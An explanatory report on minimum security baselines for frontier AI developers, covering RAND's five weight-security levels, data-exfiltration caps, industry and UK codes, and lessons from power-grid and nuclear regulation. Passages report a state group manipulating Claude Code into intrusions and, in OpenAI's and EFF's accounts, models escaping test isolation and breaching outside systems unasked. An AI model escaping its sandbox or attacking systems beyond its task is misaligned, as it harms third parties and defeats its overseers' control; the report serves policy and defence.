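# Minimum security requirements for AI models: industry input, government testing and enforcement

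## What minimum security requirements for AI models are

Minimum security requirements for AI models are rules that set the least protection every developer of very capable AI must have in place. A set of these rules is called a baseline. Governments usually write baselines with help from the companies that build the models. Since 2023, several governments have moved from collecting voluntary promises towards testing models and passing binding laws.

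The rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model leaves the class as newer ones overtake it. They chose capability over computing power or research spending because it bears more directly on risk. Legislators often want something easier to measure, so their laws tend to define the class by the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or the result of a capability test. A revenue threshold can miss a small company with a dangerous model.

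Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers that hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see how it is used. Some developers let anyone download their weights, so a rule against theft matters mainly for closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### Two meanings of security

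"Security" in this debate covers two problems. Model security means protecting the model itself from people who would steal its weights or tamper with the system. The other problem is protecting the public from what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws for a user. The UK government's 2024 consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, separated risks "to AI" from risks that "stem from AI" and asked only about risks to AI. The think tank IAPS made the same distinction. Its *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* noted that catalogues of attackers' techniques usually cover attacks on models, and recommended adding attacks that use models.

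A 2025 case shows why a rule to prevent model theft does not also prevent misuse. In mid-September, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected suspicious activity involving its programming tool Claude Code. The company concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the tool into trying to break into about 30 targets around the world, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) treats the episode as misuse. Even the strongest protection of the model's weights would not have stopped this group, because it could use the model through the product without stealing it.

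Safeguards against misuse may also fail once a model is stolen. A developer can train its model to refuse requests for help with hacking and can monitor its customers, but a thief with a copy of the weights avoids that monitoring and has time to work on removing the refusals. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) warned that thieves might steal a model before its developer had applied important safeguards. Testing a model shortly before its public release is too late to address that risk.

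Still, the two problems are connected, since theft of a more capable model can do more harm. Several developers have promised to strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, reports that Google tightened its security after a test showed that a version of its Gemini model was close to being able to help users carry out damaging cyberattacks.

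### Requirements, standards, tests and audits

A requirement is something a developer must do or achieve. A standard is a document for common and repeated use that a recognized body approves after its members reach consensus. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for the US standards agency NIST, explains this definition, which comes from the international standards organizations. A standard is compulsory only if a law, a regulator or a contract makes it so.

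In January 2026, the European standards organization ETSI (2026) announced a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement. The standard applies to AI systems in general, not only frontier ones, and addresses dangers such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. It builds on a voluntary code that the UK government wrote (techUK, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*). Companies don't have to follow the standard unless a legislature or a customer requires it.

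A test uses a set procedure to measure some characteristic, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network. Somebody still has to decide whether the resulting number is acceptable. An audit is a systematic, independent examination of records and other evidence to establish how far an organization meets its requirements. An auditor might interview staff and check access records to find out who can actually access the weights. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover the whole company, including its information security and internal use of models, and they want auditors to see non-public material. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing.

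Tests and audits are only as useful as the criteria they apply. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that is meant to ensure electrical safety but covers the cord and leaves out the heating element. A baseline that dealt only with theft of model weights would have the same defect if its purpose were to prevent cyberattacks like those of 2025. Cybersecurity Dive quoted Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, making a similar point about US government testing of AI models: "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them." A threat model describes who might attack and how.

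It also matters whether a manufacturer declares that its own product conforms or an independent body certifies it. Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits cases where failure would do little harm, where penalties are adequate, or where someone can pull bad products off the market. The theft of model weights fits these conditions badly, because nobody can recall a copied file.

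### Prescribing a control or a result

A rule can specify either the control a company must use or the result it must achieve. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a design standard for a water pipe specifies copper of a given gauge and diameter, while a performance standard specifies the pressure the pipe must withstand and how to test it, leaving the material to the manufacturer. For AI, a prescriptive rule might require every employee who handles weights to use a physical security key. An outcome-based rule might require the weights to be safe from a well-funded criminal gang and let the developer decide how. RAND's five security levels for model weights are an attempt to grade how well weights are protected.

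Mitch and colleagues compared the two approaches across US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Prescriptive rules are easier to understand and enforce, and they give everyone covered the same known protection. But security experts told the researchers that such rules can be too rigid and can become a box-ticking exercise, in which a company completes the steps and assumes it is secure. For example, requiring a fence around a university building that houses dangerous chemicals makes little sense on an open campus, where locks and access checks on the building would do more.

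Outcome-based rules avoid that problem, but they require the company to write a security plan and an official to judge, partly subjectively, whether it is good enough. Small firms may lack the staff to write one. Outcomes are also hard to test in AI security. An engineer can test a pipe by putting it under pressure, but a laboratory that has never detected a theft may have failed to notice one. The nearest equivalent to the pressure test is a penetration test, in which friendly experts try to break in, but imitating a foreign intelligence service takes unusually good experts.

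Many of the systems that Mitch and colleagues studied combine the two. For instance, they may specify access controls in detail but give a company more freedom in how it guards against disloyal employees. AI requirements seem likely to combine them too, because a few basic controls are unlikely to go out of date but much of the rest will.

### Who writes, who tests and who enforces

The cases can be compared by who writes the requirement, who tests against it, and who acts when a company fails. Officials or an industry body may write the requirement, or an industry body may draft it for a government agency to approve. The developer, a government laboratory or a private auditor may do the testing. A company that fails may be fined, lose a contract or licence, or be publicly embarrassed, though sometimes there is no consequence.

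Strength in one part of a regulatory system does not make up for weakness in another. Mitch and colleagues concluded that no single approach is best, but that a system achieves less compliance when its institutions, requirements, checks or enforcement are weak. *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, applies this point to US testing of frontier models, which is voluntary. It argues that most developers behave responsibly but "can walk away at any time", and that the responsible agency's $15 million budget is too small for systematic work.

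### Why governments ask industry, and the worry about it

Governments have good reasons to consult developers, who hold much of the relevant knowledge and keep a large part of it confidential. AI systems also change so fast that officials working alone would struggle to keep a detailed rule current. Mitch and colleagues add that industry involvement can make requirements better suited to working conditions, and that companies may take rules more seriously if they helped to shape them. Companies also depend on governments. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that technology companies could not carry out tests tied to national security on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

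The standard worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator or the rules themselves come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This can happen without bribery when the companies supply most of the experts and draft rules.

Mitch and colleagues expect that an industry-run certification scheme for AI would probably set more lenient requirements, because it would have to attract members. But strict requirements can suit large companies too, if their smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) raised this concern about the US government's testing framework, noting that the biggest developers already have security teams and government contacts. Nobody has measured either predicted effect, because the AI rules are too new.

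In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation, while Washington was still searching for an approach (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The blueprint would write recent state laws into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can fully match its expertise and access. That argument is reasonable, and OpenAI is asking for some government oversight. But federal preemption would also shield the company from stricter state laws later. Whether a company would benefit from a rule therefore tells us little about whether the rule is a good one. It is more useful to ask whether the rule would ever make the company do something it would not have done anyway, and whether someone outside the company makes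 the final decision.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes a similar division of work, in which developers inform the rules and the government has final authority to set and enforce them. ARI distrusts the developers because, by its account, each of the three leading ones has walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Even so, the binding federal standards proposed in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would start from the industry's best practice.

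### From voluntary promises to testing and law

Early measures were voluntary. In October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the UK government published the paper on emerging processes, an overview of nine kinds of safety practice at frontier companies. Among other practices, it recommended that developers protect their models with cyber, physical and personnel security, release a model only after security evaluations, and be ready to pause development if a model crossed a risk threshold before the agreed safeguards were in place. The government called the list a potential menu and did not require companies to adopt any of it.

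In July 2023, many leading companies committed to six of the nine practices, including securing model weights. The UK government later proposed adding monitoring and preventing misuse. The companies' initial commitments therefore dealt more directly with protecting the model than with policing its use.

At the November 2023 summit, the UK announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate advanced systems. The United States later built a counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' pre-release tests found safety problems that developers then fixed. The UK government also announced plans for binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems".

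By 2025 the weaknesses of voluntary promises were clear. Mitch and colleagues pointed out that developers' published frameworks were not legally binding and differed in how they measured capabilities, where they set thresholds and which controls they planned. A company that spent heavily on security could also fall behind a competitor that did not. The Trump administration had scrapped security reviews of AI as too burdensome, but in 2026 it began to reconsider after Anthropic declared its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding software flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reported. By May every major US developer had agreed to voluntary testing before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). An executive order on frontier AI followed in June.

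*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same few measures recurring in US state bills and international rules, including duties to write and publish a safety framework and to assess a model's risks. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety frameworks. But a duty to publish a framework leaves most of its content to the developer, and ARI complained in the summer of 2026 that no law yet required a company's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The federal testing framework is even harder to judge from outside, because the White House finalized it in August but had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

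## What a baseline would require: three published drafts

A research organization, an industry association and a government have each published a list of security controls that could serve as a baseline for AI developers. The lists differ most in how strong an attacker they are meant to stop and how precisely they describe each control.

The most detailed of the three drafts is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND wrote it for companies' security teams and policymakers, and stressed that its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Legislators who wanted to turn the benchmarks into law would still have to decide which models need which level of protection.

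### RAND's five security levels

RAND looked only at how to stop people from stealing, copying or imitating a model's weights, not at tampering with a model or misuse through the developer's own product. Weights deserve special attention because they combine the results of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. They are also easier to guard than research ideas, because an engineer can memorize an idea but not a terabyte of numbers.

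The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. They then listed the routes an attacker could take to the weights. They kept a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The final list has 38 routes in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, compromising a supplier or breaking into a data centre. A few apply only to AI, such as distillation, training another model to imitate the target's answers.

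Next, the experts estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Eight routes appear feasible for states but not for criminal syndicates or less capable attackers. A company can therefore add protection against criminals and still leave these routes open.

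The estimates are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about states, for which public evidence is poor. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public, so counting only public cases would understate the danger.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main controls |
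|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Encrypted weights, access limits and logs, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, prompt updates, penetration tests by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
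| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Weights on physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Level 2 is roughly what a well-run technology company would do if it applied current best practice everywhere. It does not cover insider threats, which RAND considered one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at this level.

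Level 3 is designed for attackers who may already have a staff login. Even authorized researchers can't open the file of weights. They use software that runs the model without giving them its contents. RAND suggested that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights, and that at least two people should approve any change to sensitive code. It also suggested a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. Some of the level's other measures come from the rules for US military contractors handling sensitive information.

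At level 4, developers build the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One such technology is confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area that the machine's operator can't read. The experts overwhelmingly saw it as the next step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI chips. Changes to the code that handles the weights also wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who takes over several employees' computers at night can't propose and approve a change before anybody notices.

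A layer counts as one of the independent layers in the table only if the security team believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately.

In 2024 RAND judged level 5 to be unachievable and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the controls at level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and argued mostly over details at level 3. A baseline set at one of the lower levels would therefore rest on firmer expert agreement, but it would not cover the attackers who worry governments most.

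### How long copying the weights would take

RAND's limits on outgoing data are easier to understand with an example. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), or one terabyte. Some frontier models had reached that size by 2024. Copying the file over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours.

A cap changes this, because the time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the amount of data that may leave each year. RAND's example for level 3 is a secure environment that lets out less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year. For this model, 1 percent is 10 GB, and at that rate a full copy would take 100 years. The example for level 4 is 5 percent, or 50 GB, at which a full copy would take 20 years. Level 4 has the looser cap because its cap applies to every connection between the protected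 machines and the outside world, and hardware enforces it. The level 3 cap applies only where researchers run their own code on the weights.

A thief may not need the full file. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file to 250 GB, and the model can still perform decently. To leave a further margin, RAND recommended assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file.

| Data the thief needs | At 10 GB a year | At 50 GB a year |
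|---|---|---|
| Full file, 1,000 GB | 100 years | 20 years |
| Rounded copy, 250 GB | 25 years | 5 years |
| A tenth of the file, 100 GB | 10 years | 2 years |

After two years, the stolen model would no longer count as frontier under Brundage and colleagues' one-year definition, though it could still be dangerous.

The cap has to apply to everyone's combined output. RAND suggested that approved researchers might each get 1 GB a month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take out the full file, but 50 together could do it in 20 months. Their combined 600 GB a year would be 60 times the 1 percent cap. To stay within the cap, each of the 50 could take out only about 17 MB a month.

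A strict cap also interferes with ordinary business. For this model, 50 GB a year is about 1.6 kilobytes, or 260 words of plain English, a second, including answers to customers. A popular chatbot sends out far more. RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. RAND wanted more research before anyone set a threshold.

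There is also much that a cap does not stop:

- It does nothing about a thief who physically removes a storage device, or about a forgotten copy on a machine outside the protected system.
- A competitor can still use the model's ordinary answers to train an imitation.
- A customer can still misuse the model through the product, as the attackers did with Claude Code in 2025.
- The commands for a cyberattack take up very little data, so a cap on outgoing data would hardly slow down a model that was attacking other computers.

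The method also depends on frontier models being large. RAND warned that such limits might stop being practical if much smaller models became equally dangerous.

### Later work and where developers stand

A company can protect its weights well and still lose the methods it used to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's five levels to this problem. An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who learned the latest techniques could skip years of research.

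Insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, so a developer can't lock them in one place. The researchers found 44 routes by which an insight could leak, and the participants in their study rated human weaknesses as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. For example, an employee might say too much at a conference. The main defence is compartmentalization, or dividing up knowledge so that few people know the whole. At the two highest levels, this could involve restricting researchers' travel and communication, which would intrude on their work much more than a guarded server does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore accept that a company might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights.

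They leave open whether any company should aim that high. Their framework describes what it would probably take to protect something against a certain attacker, if a developer wants to do so.

There is little public evidence of how secure developers' systems are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that the measures at the lower levels match best practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing", but they did not inspect any company to confirm this. Outsiders would struggle to do so, because developers have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret.

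Failures provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes what happened when the company tested its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. The incident shows that a leading developer failed to contain its own models during a test. It does not put OpenAI at any particular level on RAND's scale, which concerns the theft of weights by people.

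### The industry's own draft

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of frontier AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices draws on what member companies have published and on discussions with their security experts. The brief loosely follows the secure by design approach, in which engineers consider security from the start of a product's life instead of adding it at the end.

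Most of the recommended practices are long-standing principles of computer security, and they work best together. Suppose an attacker obtains a researcher's password. Strong multifactor login may stop the attacker, because the password alone isn't enough. Under zero trust, the company's systems keep checking the user's identity and device, even for someone already on the internal network. Least privilege means the researcher's account can reach only what the researcher needs for the job. If the attacker still reaches a critical operation, such as changing who may access the weights, a second administrator has to take part. Using several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not compromise the system, is called defence in depth.

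The Frontier Model Forum also recommends encrypting the weights, hiring hackers to test defences, and checking regularly for signs that an intruder is already inside. It says developers should use licensing agreements to extend their security controls to other companies that distribute their models, and should monitor and enforce those agreements. A copy of the weights stolen from a poorly protected partner is as useful to a thief as one stolen from the developer.

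The Forum's practices overlap a lot with RAND's levels 2 and 3 but are much less exact. At level 3, RAND wants companies to install critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven days on the systems that serve customers. The Forum recommends managing updates but sets no deadline. An inspector could catch a company that missed RAND's deadlines, but would struggle to tell whether one had failed to follow the Forum's recommendation. The Forum also doesn't specify how capable an attacker its practices should stop.

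This vagueness is understandable in a document that aims to record consensus among competitors. The Forum called its recommendations a starting point and said they might not apply to every firm in every situation. They probably describe what its members already do, or at least what they can all accept, so making them law unchanged might change little at those companies. It could still help bring a careless newcomer up to the same standard.

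The list of existing standards may be the most useful part for a legislator. The Frontier Model Forum recommends building minimum baselines on standards and best practices such as the CIS Controls, a widely used list of basic defences. It also points companies to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a company's controls. The Forum considers that independent audits can be worthwhile even when no law requires them, because they can reveal gaps.

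### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government consulted the public much more on its draft. It published a proposed code in May 2024, received 123 responses over the next three months and released the final version in January 2025. According to the *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80 percent of those who answered the question supported the government's plan to write a voluntary code and then turn it into a global standard. Support for the 12 draft principles ranged from 83 to 90 percent.

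The companies were less enthusiastic than these figures suggest. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, reported that most members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code. Both results can be true because the government counted responses, and one response from a trade association could represent the views of many companies.

In response to the consultation, the UK government added a 13th principle to the code about the end of a system's life, so that developers dispose of old models and data securely or transfer them properly. It also dropped the term "data controller", which already had a different meaning in data protection law, and widened the definition of a developer to include people who adapt existing models.

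The government kept to its plan on the two questions that mattered most for enforcement. Some respondents wanted the requirements to be mandatory, but the government left them voluntary, citing broad support for its approach. Many also asked for more detail. Only 45 percent thought the draft was detailed enough, which the government described as a majority, and 32 percent thought it was not. The government did not want to make the code prescriptive, so it left the detail to a separate implementation guide. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, wrote the guide, according to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025).

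At the design stage, the code asks organizations to train their staff, assess threats and plan for human oversight. During development, it asks them to keep an inventory of their models and data, secure their infrastructure and suppliers, document their work and test the system. Later principles cover informing users, installing updates, monitoring the system's behaviour and disposing of it.

Much of this goes beyond RAND's focus on theft. For instance, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) requires developers to document where they obtained public training data. If someone later discovers that an attacker poisoned a website, the developer can check whether it trained its model on data from that site. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for the model components they share, so recipients can check that nobody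 has altered them.

The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *shall* test every model they release, but they only *should* use independent security testers, so a company could meet every requirement with its own staff doing all the testing.

The UK government's code has one sentence on protecting weights, under which developers shall put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. The code does not specify what these protections are or which attackers they should stop. A start-up that makes a customer service chatbot and a company with a model that can break into banks could read the sentence very differently. That flexibility suits a code for all kinds of AI systems, but makes it a weak baseline for frontier models. Other rules fill this gap in different ways. Under the EU's code of practice, developers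 are to set a security goal, and some US state laws include duties to protect weights.

The government planned from the start to hand the code to ETSI. It chose ETSI because industry plays a key role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. The code became the basis for ETSI's technical specification TS 104 223. *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, a set of slides from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, shows that officials then consulted other standards bodies about upgrading the specification to a European standard, partly to align it with the EU's AI Act. ETSI announced the European standard in January 2026.

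This route gave the British draft international reach and gave industry a larger part in the final wording. The government promised to update its own code to match whatever ETSI adopted.

The UK has since begun work on practices specifically for frontier developers, again without seeking to make them mandatory. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially during development. AISI wants to help developers agree on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

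### Whether established practice is enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues that developers could avoid much of the trouble by doing what security experts have recommended for years. Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, cite reports on the Hugging Face incident and argue that stronger monitoring and sandboxing (running a risky program in a closed environment where it cannot reach other systems) could have prevented or at least limited it. They want any new law to focus on demonstrated risks and gaps in existing law.

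Two months later, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) applied the argument to more incidents. AI systems had breached numerous outside websites during testing, including the Australian healthcare system's, and the developers had noticed most of the breaches only long afterwards. McKinney and Python blamed a failure to take basic precautions and concluded that ordinary security protocols would probably have prevented the incidents.

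This is a good argument about those incidents, because it starts from things that went wrong and the remedies already exist. RAND's work partly supports it. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that solid foundations are important, and RAND generally advised companies to get one level's controls working well before spending money on the next. OpenAI, the best-known offender, itself wants governments to require developers, and the companies that host and use models, to secure the systems they control.

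The main reply is that established practice has never been enough to stop a determined state. On RAND's scale, a company that applies best practice everywhere reaches level 2, which should stop professional hackers making a moderate effort. In 2024 RAND wrote that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

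Ordinary certification does not close this gap. A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company's controls are suitable and, in the fuller version of the report, whether they worked over a period of months, but doesn't try to break in with the resources of a foreign intelligence service. Even FedRAMP High, a demanding set of US government security requirements for cloud services, is only one item in RAND's long list for level 4.

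The two sides also discuss different harms. EFF's examples involve models that damaged other people's systems during tests, whereas RAND was concerned with model theft. A company could guard its weights at level 3 and still run a badly isolated test, and even a perfect sandbox would not stop an engineer from selling the weights.

EFF's priorities make sense for the next few months, because weak monitoring has already caused harm and companies can fix it quickly. But developers can't put off the harder work until the basics are perfect. Some measures at RAND's highest levels, such as redesigned data centres, could take years to build. RAND advises companies that expect to need them soon to start on the slowest ones while they complete the lower levels.

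## How older industries set and enforced security rules

Governments and industry bodies have spent decades turning lists of security controls into rules that companies must follow. Mitch and colleagues prepared case studies of seven of these systems in the United States to see what AI regulators could borrow from them. They reviewed academic, government and industry literature, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few interviewees worked at an AI developer, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk because a new administration was taking over.

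| What the rules protect | Who writes them | Who checks | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants (CFATS) | Department of Homeland Security | The department, which reviews each site's security plan | A compulsory repair plan, until the law expired in 2023 |
| Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The commission's inspectors | Fines, loss of its operating licence |
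| Health records (HIPAA) | Department of Health and Human Services | The department, through random audits and investigations | Fines, public listing of breaches, prison in the worst cases |
| The power grid (NERC CIP) | An industry body, with federal approval | The industry body and its regional partners | Fines |
| Payment card data (PCI DSS) | An industry council | Mainly outside assessors and automated scans | Action by the industry itself |
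| Classified information held by contractors (NISP) | The federal government | A Defense Department agency | Loss of clearance, prison for people who leak secrets |
| Other sensitive military information (DFARS) | Defense Department | At first the contractors themselves, now often outside assessors | Loss of contracts |

The researchers also drew on an eighth system, FedRAMP, through which the federal government approves cloud services for its own use. A provider that doesn't meet the requirements can lose its approval.

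Who led the rule-making usually depended on why an industry adopted rules. Utilities share one grid and merchants share the card networks, so one careless company can hurt all the others, and these industries wrote their own standards. A radiation leak or a theft of toxic chemicals mostly harms people outside the company. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. The federal government took charge in the nuclear and chemical industries, and also where the aim was to protect its own secrets.

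### Where compliance broke down

Companies that assessed their own security often did it badly. In the early years of the health privacy rules, the government relied mainly on hospitals, insurers and other organizations to assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample, they found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. In 2019, Pentagon auditors found similar problems among contractors that had vouched for their own security.

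Inspection costs money, though. The health rules cover more than a million organizations, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 percent and at one point reached 60, or about one for every 17,000 organizations. Similarly, FedRAMP approved cloud services so slowly that some agencies used services without approval.

Outside checks can also be unreliable. When researchers tested the scanners that check compliance with the payment card standard, some did not consistently detect known weaknesses. As a result, companies with serious security holes sometimes received certificates.

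Neither government nor industry was clearly better at writing rules. Federal auditors found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. They also found that the power industry's standards left out some practices recommended by a leading standards organization.

Regulators rarely used their harshest penalties. They usually told a company to fix the problem by a deadline and reserved punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

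All these findings are about compliance. Mitch and colleagues could not say which system produced the best security, because there is too little public data on how secure the companies were.

### The power grid, from draft to fine

Reliability rules for the power grid were voluntary at first. In 1965 a blackout cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, and the industry later set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write reliability standards. Some utilities didn't fully follow them, and NERC asked for legal powers. Congress agreed in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

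The standards have been mandatory since 2007. NERC writes them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and either body can enforce them. FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator, also works under a federal agency.

NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) describes how a standard comes about:

1. Anyone may propose one. A committee decides whether to accept the proposal and asks the public for comments.
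2. A team of industry volunteers writes a draft and publishes it for 45 days of comments.
3. Voters from ten groups, including power generators, grid owners, large customers and public officials, decide whether to approve it. If they reject it, the team usually revises the draft and tries again.
4. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC, which takes further comments before it decides.

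A recent cybersecurity rule shows how long it takes to introduce security requirements. Earlier standards concentrated on keeping attackers out of a utility's control network and did not require the utility to monitor activity inside it. An intruder who got past the defences, or a supplier with a legitimate login, could therefore do harm unnoticed. In January 2023 FERC ordered NERC to close this gap. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025) gives most of the later dates.

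| Date | Step | Months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write a rule | 0 |
| 24 June 2024 | NERC submits the rule | 17 |
| 19 September 2024 | FERC proposes to approve it and asks for comments | 20 |
| 26 June 2025 | FERC approves it | 29 |
| 2 September 2025 | The approval takes effect | 31 |

FERC's network monitoring rule for electric utilities was an easy case, since nobody who commented opposed its approval, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*. Utilities must detect unusual activity, keep the relevant data and protect it from tampering, but they can choose their own tools.

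NERC's rule was narrower than FERC had ordered. It required utilities to monitor only the networks inside their electronic perimeters, where NERC thought the industry's limited resources would do the most good. FERC also wanted utilities to monitor the systems that control electronic and physical access, including those outside the perimeter, because an attacker who took over one of them could enter the network disguised as trusted traffic. FERC was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because its 2023 order had not defined the area it wanted to protect. It approved the narrower rule and gave NERC until September 2026 to write a wider one, more than three and a half years after the original order.

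Utilities may then get years to comply. In July 2024 NERC submitted 11 revised standards to accommodate virtualization, the common practice of running several simulated computers on one machine. FERC approved them in March 2026, and they take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) also addressed an exception, "per system capability", that NERC had written into several requirements. FERC was concerned that utilities could apply the exception themselves. A short phrase like this can greatly weaken a rule, so a regulator that lets industry write the first draft needs staff who can spot such phrases.

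NERC's own task force thinks the process for setting standards is too slow. It described the repeated rounds of comments and voting as "Lather, Rinse, Repeat", and found that voters often rejected drafts because they worried about how auditors would read them. The number of registered voters fell by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024. In 2024 NERC's board twice used emergency powers to finish standards that FERC had demanded, after the usual process failed to produce agreement. It had held those powers for more than a decade without using them. The board accepted an overhaul of the process in February 2026, and NERC planned to phase it in from May, according to *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*.

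When a utility breaks a standard, one of NERC's regional partners often negotiates a settlement. Six utilities owned by Exelon agreed to pay $1.8 million, an average of $300,000 each, and FERC approved the penalty, according to the trade publication RTO Insider. The grid operator PJM agreed to pay $140,000 for violations at several sites, including two nuclear ones. Certrec, a company that sells compliance services, lists penalties of $20,000 and $120,000 for breaking a standard on equipment ratings. That standard doesn't concern cybersecurity, but the same law governs penalties under the standards that do. A large utility probably worries less about penalties of this size than about the publicity and the cost of fixing the problem.

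### What carries over to AI

Inspecting frontier developers would be much easier than inspecting health care providers because there are so few of them. A small team could visit every company and learn its systems. Mitch and colleagues also expect that regulators could tailor their oversight to each developer.

Utilities, like AI developers, have much of the expertise needed to write good rules, but NERC designed its voting system so that no two groups could dominate. This is possible because generators, grid owners and customers want different things. Even so, the two groups that represent electricity users have long been short of members. A vote among a handful of AI developers would lack this balance unless outsiders held many of the seats.

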